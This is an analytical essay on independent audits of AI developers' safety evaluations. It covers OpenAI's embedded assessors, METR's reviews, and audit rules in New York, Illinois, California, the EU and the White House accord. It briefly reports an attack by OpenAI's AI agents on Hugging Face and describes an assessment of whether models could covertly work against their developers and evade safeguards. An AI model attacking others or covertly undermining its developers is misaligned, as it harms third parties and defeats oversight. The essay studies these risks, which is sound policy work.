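OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October, and two of them linked their firing to contact with outside evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives their accounts. Mikita Balesni wrote that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked confidential information, which he denied. Tomek Korbak had been the technical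 contact for METR and Redwood Research when they examined OpenAI's internal records about an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a software company. He wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The third, Jasmine Wang, said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

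OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three fired researchers had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. Its research leaders wrote in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. They also said the company was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. Balesni called the firings pretextual, and METR declined to comment.

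Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. Either way, the dispute could affect audits, because employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. The three researchers warned that their firing was already having a chilling effect on former colleagues. Such reticence would especially harm an audit of choice, since employees may be the only people who remember a test the company considered and dropped. A developer could reduce the problem by telling its staff in writing what they may share with evaluators.

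### OpenAI's first embedded evaluators

OpenAI announced its first agreements on November 16, 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets out protocols on matters such as scope, disputes, conversations with employees and publication. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also presents the program as supporting its commitments under the White House accord.

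Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. METR will do two assessments related to OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training based on rewards. Transluce will examine the evaluations OpenAI uses to check how models behave after training, and look for gaps and possible improvements.

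Transluce's job comes closest to an audit of which evaluations OpenAI chose. The published description doesn't mention limits as narrow as those OpenAI set for the gpt-oss review, and the job includes looking for what the evaluations fail to cover. But Transluce could suggest improvements without saying whether the current evaluations support OpenAI's safety claims.

Critics say the assessors' access falls well short of the "employee-like access" to internal systems that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objects that none of them can read Slack, where employees discuss their work (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's assessors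 must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and can ask the company for a statement about something they learned informally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program and considers the partners credible, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

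The criticism about employees and Slack seems the most serious one for judging the choice of evaluations. OpenAI says assessors can get source code, evaluation data, technical documents and discussions with the researchers responsible, depending on what each assessment needs. That should be enough to work out what an existing test measures, but it is less likely to reveal an argument from six months earlier about whether to run a different test.

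### Research on audits of whole systems

Academic work on AI audits gives some idea of how unusual METR's reviews are. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews research on audits that examine how an AI system's parts work together and with their surroundings, instead of the model alone. This broader scope matters for the choice of tests because a developer may test only the model but make a claim about the whole product, as Larkfield did when it left out the tools customers can use.

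Aviation audits require independent auditors who follow a traceable process under a standard or certification framework and test at the level where a fault could occur. Detecting a fault in the whole system therefore requires testing the whole system. Davis and colleagues found that AI audits still fall well short of traditional expectations like these. They also cite earlier research in which more than 57 percent of responsible AI measures targeted the model and only 3 percent targeted the full system.

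One literature review started with 4,259 documents, most of them from a November 2024 search of six research databases, and kept 58. About 38 propose or describe an approach to auditing instead of applying an existing one, and only about 17 deal with general-purpose, generative or similar AI. Healthcare is the most common application.

The sample is a limited guide to current practice because all of METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic came after the search, and a search of research databases would probably miss a review published only in a company's system card. The researchers also left out documents from ISO and IEEE, two large standards bodies, so the sample can't show how good the available standards are. It does suggest that, at the end of 2024, researchers had proposed many more ways to audit whole AI systems than they had tried.

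### How often reviewers have judged the choice

METR judged at least part of the developer's choice of evidence in all four of its reviews, and in three it said publicly that a particular piece of evidence was unsuitable for its purpose. In 2025 it wrote that being easy to trick was barely any evidence about how reliably Opus 4 handles complex tasks. In March 2026 it doubted that the employee survey would reliably catch dangerous abilities. In May it went further, writing that the survey could not establish that such abilities were very unlikely. An outside reviewer can therefore publicly reject a developer's choice of evidence, even without agreed criteria for AI. But four reviews by one nonprofit are a small record, and Transluce's work for OpenAI would be the first addition to it.

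METR questioned which risks Anthropic had considered, the evidence both companies used, and how OpenAI treated refusals. It made the least progress on thresholds, which outside reviewers cannot assess unless the company discloses them. OpenAI kept its thresholds secret, and Anthropic had not said how much misbehavior would be too much.

Outside review also remains optional in some cases. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, can request an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not yet requested one.

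The published record may also be more favorable to developers than the reviewers' own assessments were. OpenAI's contracts require outside testers to get its written approval before publishing their results. It asked METR to remove a comparison between the draft and final versions of the gpt-oss paper, although METR says its conclusions didn't change. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's two 2026 reviews entirely but didn't. It also let METR say publicly throughout that the reviews were under way, so people would at least have noticed if one had never appeared.

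## Who decides which evaluations count

In every METR review of OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer chose its evidence before METR saw it. The auditor could choose the evaluations instead, or a law or standards body could prescribe them.

| | The developer chooses | The auditor chooses | A law or standards body prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor can say | Whether the developer's tests suit its claim | What the auditor's own tests show about the claim | Whether the developer ran the required tests correctly |
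| How a developer can game it | Weaken the claim, or look for a lenient auditor | Hire an auditor whose tests are easy, or limit its time and access | Train the model for the test, or argue that the rule doesn't apply |
| Who answers for a bad choice | The developer, and the auditor if it accepted the choice | The auditor | The lawmakers or the standards body |

### Leaving the choice to the developer

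A developer usually knows its model and customers better than any outsider, so it is well placed to design tests. Because the auditor didn't design them, it has no stake in defending them. If Larkfield's hacking exercises are too short, its auditor can say so without admitting a mistake of its own.

The drawback is that the auditor starts from the developer's idea of the risk. An auditor who receives 40 hacking exercises will probably spend most of the engagement thinking about them. The developer can also limit what the auditor may object to, as OpenAI did when it told METR which kinds of recommendation it would consider.

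When a test turns out to be useless, it can be unclear whether the developer who selected it or the auditor who accepted it is responsible. An audit report could prevent some of this confusion by stating that the developer is responsible for choosing suitable tests and the auditor for the opinion on that choice.

### Letting the auditor choose

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own metrics and criteria. They also want to protect those criteria from gaming, which is harder if the developer hasn't seen the tests.

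The auditor can also say more about the model, because the auditor can run a missing test itself instead of only calling the developer's evidence weak.

Different auditors may choose different tests. Suppose one uses written troubleshooting questions and another uses a laboratory trial, and each finds that its client's model gives novices little help. A regulator couldn't tell from these results whether the two models were equally safe. A developer that knew how both auditors worked could also hire the one with the easier test, and so still influence which test is used.

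Brundage and colleagues would limit this with standardized terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors. They would also let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. That distinction could be hard to apply when the dispute is over which evaluations to run. A developer who tells the auditor that no real attacker would work the way the test assumes may be correcting an error or trying to get an easier test.

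The proposal would also create work for organizations that evaluate AI, and the paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions. Evaluators, like developers, have an interest in how much freedom auditors get. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, and the paper states that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

### Writing the evaluation into law

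New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 prescribes a measure of bias for certain software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have checked the software for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The city's rules tell the auditor what to calculate. For software that selects candidates, the main figure is the impact ratio:

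*impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the group selected most often*

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job. The software selects 80 of the men (40 percent) and 45 of the women (30 percent) for interviews. The impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these with sex.

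The law doesn't set a minimum ratio. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination, but under this law an employer whose software scores 0.75 can publish the figure and keep using the software.

The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the software picks people who would be good at the job. Software that chose applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample, so it would do well in the audit despite being useless. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the software disadvantages older or disabled applicants either, because the required calculation covers only sex, race and ethnicity.

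Few employers seem to have published the required disclosures. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The others may not have broken the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their software does this, and an outsider usually can't tell whether an employer that published nothing is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. The low numbers are consistent with CDT's view that the law is too narrow.

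Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's own auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Prescribing the measure still has advantages. Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratio, and readers don't have to trust anyone's judgment about which formula to use. An employer can't get a better result by finding an auditor who uses a more favorable measure. If every AI developer had to run the same biology quiz, a government could at least compare their scores.

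However, a fixed formula probably suits hiring better than AI safety, because a model can be trained on the answers to a fixed test. Under an exception like New Zealand's for legally required measures, the auditor could ignore this problem. Lawmakers, who don't sign the audit report, would be responsible for the outdated test.

### Illinois requires an audit of compliance

Illinois adopted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Illinois was the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, and applies to developers of the most powerful models if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* puts the penalty at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later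 ones.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, requires each large developer to publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework describes how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer", so the developer sets its own thresholds.

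Each year, an outside firm performs "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Its report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. If the framework specifies a biology quiz with a 50 percent threshold, the auditor can check that the developer used that quiz and threshold. The bill does not directly require the auditor to assess whether the quiz was a good test to choose.

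The bill also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but that may not help much. Under ISAE 3000, auditors can presume that criteria set by law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. The auditor could therefore treat the statute's list of topics as the criteria and find that the developer's framework addresses each one.

Auditors may have another way to question a developer's choice of evaluations. The same section prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", and the auditor has to check compliance with the whole section. If a developer announces that novices can't get serious help with biological weapons, and its only evidence is the quiz, an auditor could reasonably ask whether the announcement is misleading. The auditor would then have to consider what the quiz measures.

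The prohibition doesn't apply to statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The developer would presumably argue that other companies use similar quizzes. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so claims about smaller harms, such as wrong drug doses or emotional dependence, would usually fall outside the prohibition. Courts haven't settled how far an auditor's duty extends here, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

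### California regulates the auditors

In September 2026, California adopted two laws about who may audit AI systems, but neither requires a developer to have an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes them as a mandatory register and a voluntary higher tier.

AB 1405 creates the register. From January 1, 2029, nobody in the state may sell or perform a covered AI audit without registering. The laws define a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that are "necessary for compliance with state law". Like the Illinois law, this definition concerns compliance, so an organization that only tests what a model knows about biology might not be doing a covered audit.

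SB 813 lets auditors apply for government credentials as independent verification organizations. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. One set was for legal compliance, and the other was for judging whether a system "substantially exceeds minimum requirements and reflects emerging best practices". The second set would have given auditors more reason to examine the choice of tests.

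The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that, under the final law, a state agency convenes working groups of interested parties to set the standards. Those standards largely determine how much a California auditor may judge. An order that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 18 requires the agency to publish its criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

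SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, originally required audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that legislators removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns.

### New York, the European Union and the White House accord

New York's amended RAISE Act gives auditors no comparable role. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the act uses much the same template as the California and Illinois laws, but Latham & Watkins find nothing in it like the Illinois audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the act with California's law and parts of the European Union's AI Act, which generally have developers assess their own risks and disclose how they did so. A developer in New York may hire an auditor to judge its evaluations,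 but the act doesn't require this.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more detailed standards for test quality. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for evaluations that are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. An outsider can therefore cite the code when objecting to a quiz that doesn't predict what novices could do.

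The code also calls for qualified independent evaluators to test developers' riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched but couldn't find anyone qualified. It doesn't call for these evaluators to judge whether the developer's own tests support its claims, and the developer writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk.

The White House accord of September 2026 is looser. As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the outside auditor or evaluator is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". If a company intends to run a biology quiz before each release and does so, that control operates as intended. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor, so an auditor might object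 if a company didn't test for one of them at all. The signatories also agreed to meet and establish standards, which leaves the companies to write the rules for their own auditors.

An auditor can go further than these rules require if the contract allows it, and the Larkfield audit would be legal in any of these places. But a developer could satisfy the Illinois audit requirement or the accord with a report that doesn't address whether the developer's evaluations were suitable, unless the regulator takes a broad view of what counts as misleading.

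### The proposal for licensed verifiers

Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposes dividing the decision between governments and specialists. Scholl describes and criticizes the plan in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The government would set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license independent organizations to verify that developers meet them. Developers could choose to join, and those certified by a verifier would get some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to ensure the required outcomes could lose its license.

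Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that this would "insulate the facts" from politics. Elected officials would decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists would decide how to measure it. Verifiers could also adopt a better test without waiting for a new law.

Having a government set the standard and letting verifiers choose the tests works best when people can observe the outcome. If a government limits how many times per million miles a self-driving car may crash, crash records will eventually show whether the verifier's tests were any good. A government can't wait for similar records on biological weapons, so it would have to rely on the verifier's estimate of the risk, which comes from the tests the verifier chose. A verifier that chose an easy test would then report a low risk and appear to have met the standard.

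Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks a market in verifiers would reward this. He compares verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and took their business elsewhere if an agency wouldn't give the top rating. The agencies also had government certification. The penalties for bad ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten the agencies' survival, while a strict agency would have lost customers immediately. Scholl expects verifiers to do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and cost.

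His argument seems especially strong when applied to the choice of tests. Anyone who has the transcripts can prove that a verifier miscounted the answers to a quiz, but a verifier that accepts an unsuitable quiz can defend this as professional judgment. A lenient verifier therefore risks less by approving weak tests than by falsifying results.

Customers may not push back either. Scholl points out that someone buying a building wants a strict fire code, because they don't want their own building to burn down. A company buying an AI model might prefer one with light oversight and more features, since most of the people a biological weapon would harm aren't its customers. Insurers are an exception, but only for losses they would have to pay for.

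One remedy is for the state to assign verifiers at random. Suppose ten firms have licenses and two of them would accept the biology quiz. A developer that can choose will hire one of those two. Under random assignment, its chance of getting one is 20 percent. If it releases four models a year, with a new draw for each, its chance of getting a lenient verifier every time is 0.2⁴, or about 0.2 percent.

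Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. This is a real drawback, since a firm with an excellent laboratory trial would get no more work than one with an outdated quiz. The state could send more work to better verifiers, but it would then need a way to measure their quality. Catastrophes are rare, so the state would have to examine the verifiers' reasoning rather than wait for their mistakes to hurt someone.

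### What California's expert group recommended

Newsom's September order also asked a group of experts how to strengthen the state's laws. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight* (2026), one idea was to verify developers' safety documents "pursuant to standards deemed adequate by an independent verification organization". The verifiers would have decided which standards were good enough.

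Under the recommendations Newsom released on November 18, the state would decide which evaluations count. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) quotes the principle that "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards". According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verifiers would turn the standards into testing procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. The recommendations aren't binding, and most would need new legislation.

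This is close to Fathom's plan, but with mandatory testing and more state control. One of the four experts, Gillian Hadfield, had proposed a similar licensing system in 2023 with Jack Clark of Anthropic. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the group also suggested the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies hire them. That would answer much of Scholl's objection, but it would harm competition in the way he describes.

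It leaves open who would check the verifiers' tests. Two verifiers could still turn the same state standard into very different tests. The regulator could see the difference from unredacted findings, but it would need staff who could tell which test was better.

The recommendations cover only catastrophic risk and leave out harms such as discrimination by automated systems and threats to children's mental health. CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "fail to consider the most consequential mechanisms of risk", neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. Members of the California group reply that building a system of qualified auditors for catastrophic risks will make it easier to test for other harms later. The institutions may be reusable, but other harms may require different expertise, since a specialist in viruses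 won't necessarily know how to test a chatbot used by teenagers.

CDT's warning about protecting companies also applies to any plan that gives certified developers legal protection. Suppose a verifier approves a model based on an unsuitable test, and someone then uses the model to cause harm. The certificate might shield the developer from a lawsuit, and the verifier would lose at most its license, so the person harmed might get no compensation from either. A legislature could avoid this by limiting the protection to risks that the verifier tested properly, but a court would then have to decide whether the testing was adequate.

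The state could sensibly specify which claims developers must support and let developers propose the tests. Auditors could add tests and would have to state publicly whether the whole set was suitable. Developers then couldn't weaken their claims to fit their evidence, and the law wouldn't make any test permanent by naming it. This arrangement would still depend on auditors being willing and able to reject bad tests.

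### Who pays the auditor

Developers usually pay for their own audits, and even evaluators they don't pay depend on them for access. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said evaluators had told her "we have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, CalMatters reports.

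The Illinois bill prohibits the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars payments that depend on the audit's result, so a developer can't offer a bonus for a clean report. But the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, which gives an auditor who wants to keep the client much the same incentive as a bonus would.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. With a fund, an auditor's fee would no longer depend on whether the developer was satisfied, but somebody would have to decide who gets the money. If the developers made that decision together, an auditor who was strict with one of them might lose work with all of them.

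Pooled payment also doesn't guarantee access, because a developer could keep paying into the fund and refuse to let a particular evaluator back in. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the company's own safety employees. They also want evaluators to keep full editorial control. Admitting several groups would make it harder for a developer to silence one critic, but the developer would have to share its secrets with more people and answer the same questions more often.

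### When auditors review their own work

An auditor that designs a test and later judges whether it was suitable is reviewing its own work, even if it never worked for the developer. For example, if SecureBio audited a safety claim that relied on its Virology Capabilities Test, it would have to decide whether its own test was good evidence. It might do this honestly, but it would have a reputation to protect.

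AB 1405 bars registered auditors from evaluating their own prior work and from assigning anyone who had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company within the previous 12 months. These rules would clearly stop a consultant from designing a developer's test suite in March and auditing it in September. It is less clear whether they would apply to a test that an auditor designs during the audit, since that isn't prior work in the usual sense.

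A strict rule would exclude needed expertise because so few people know how to build these tests. The person who wrote the best virology benchmark may also be the most likely to notice when a developer misuses it. A workable compromise would let that person advise the audit team and explain the test's limits, while someone else decides whether the test supports the claim.

### Who is qualified

The skills an audit needs rarely exist in one organization. According to Jefferson Public Radio, CDT's guidelines for policymakers list privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and recommend that audits also examine incentives inside the company. An audit of the biology quiz would need a virologist, someone who can elicit a model's knowledge, and someone who understands evidence and sampling.

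Accredited audit firms have a commercial interest in how regulators define auditors' qualifications. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the White House accord for not saying who may conduct its assessments or what independence requires. She writes that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of vastly different rigor. She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews, and notes that accreditation is one way to verify competence. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, which the article discloses, and would probably gain customers from such rules.

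Her criticism of the accord is nonetheless correct, and she doesn't claim that accountants can do the work alone. In her view, technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

Accreditation could easily favor whatever is simplest to check, such as whether a firm has written procedures, insurance and enough staff. Those are useful, but a firm could have all of them and still accept the biology quiz. Smaller research groups might be better at spotting the problem with the quiz but less able to handle the paperwork.

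The main remedies all have costs:

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| State assigns auditors | Developers look for lenient ones | Good auditors gain less from being good |
| Common fund pays auditors | Auditors want to keep a client | Someone has to allocate the money fairly |
| Auditors can't judge their own tests | Auditors defend their own work | Some of the best experts can't take part |
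| Waiting period between jobs at developers and auditors | Auditors judge former colleagues, or hope to join them | Fewer people are available |
| Several organizations share an audit | No firm has all the skills | Responsibility for the conclusion may be unclear |
| Licenses or accreditation | Unqualified firms sell audits | New firms find it harder to enter |

Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation program with tiers and specialties, so that a firm could qualify to audit claims about hacking but not about biology. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

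Such a body could review how auditors judge the choice of tests by reading their reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. O'Shaughnessy of CDT warns that companies often do only the minimum when they undergo an assessment just to satisfy a law. Auditors could treat inspections the same way, writing longer justifications for the same weak tests.

An accrediting body could also test auditors' judgment by giving applicants the files from several invented audits, some with sound evidence and some with a serious flaw, such as Larkfield's missing tools or a quiz that counts refusals as wrong answers. Applicants who approved the flawed evidence wouldn't qualify. Someone would have to keep writing new cases, and the examiners might miss the same problems as everyone else, but firms couldn't pass just by having their paperwork in order.
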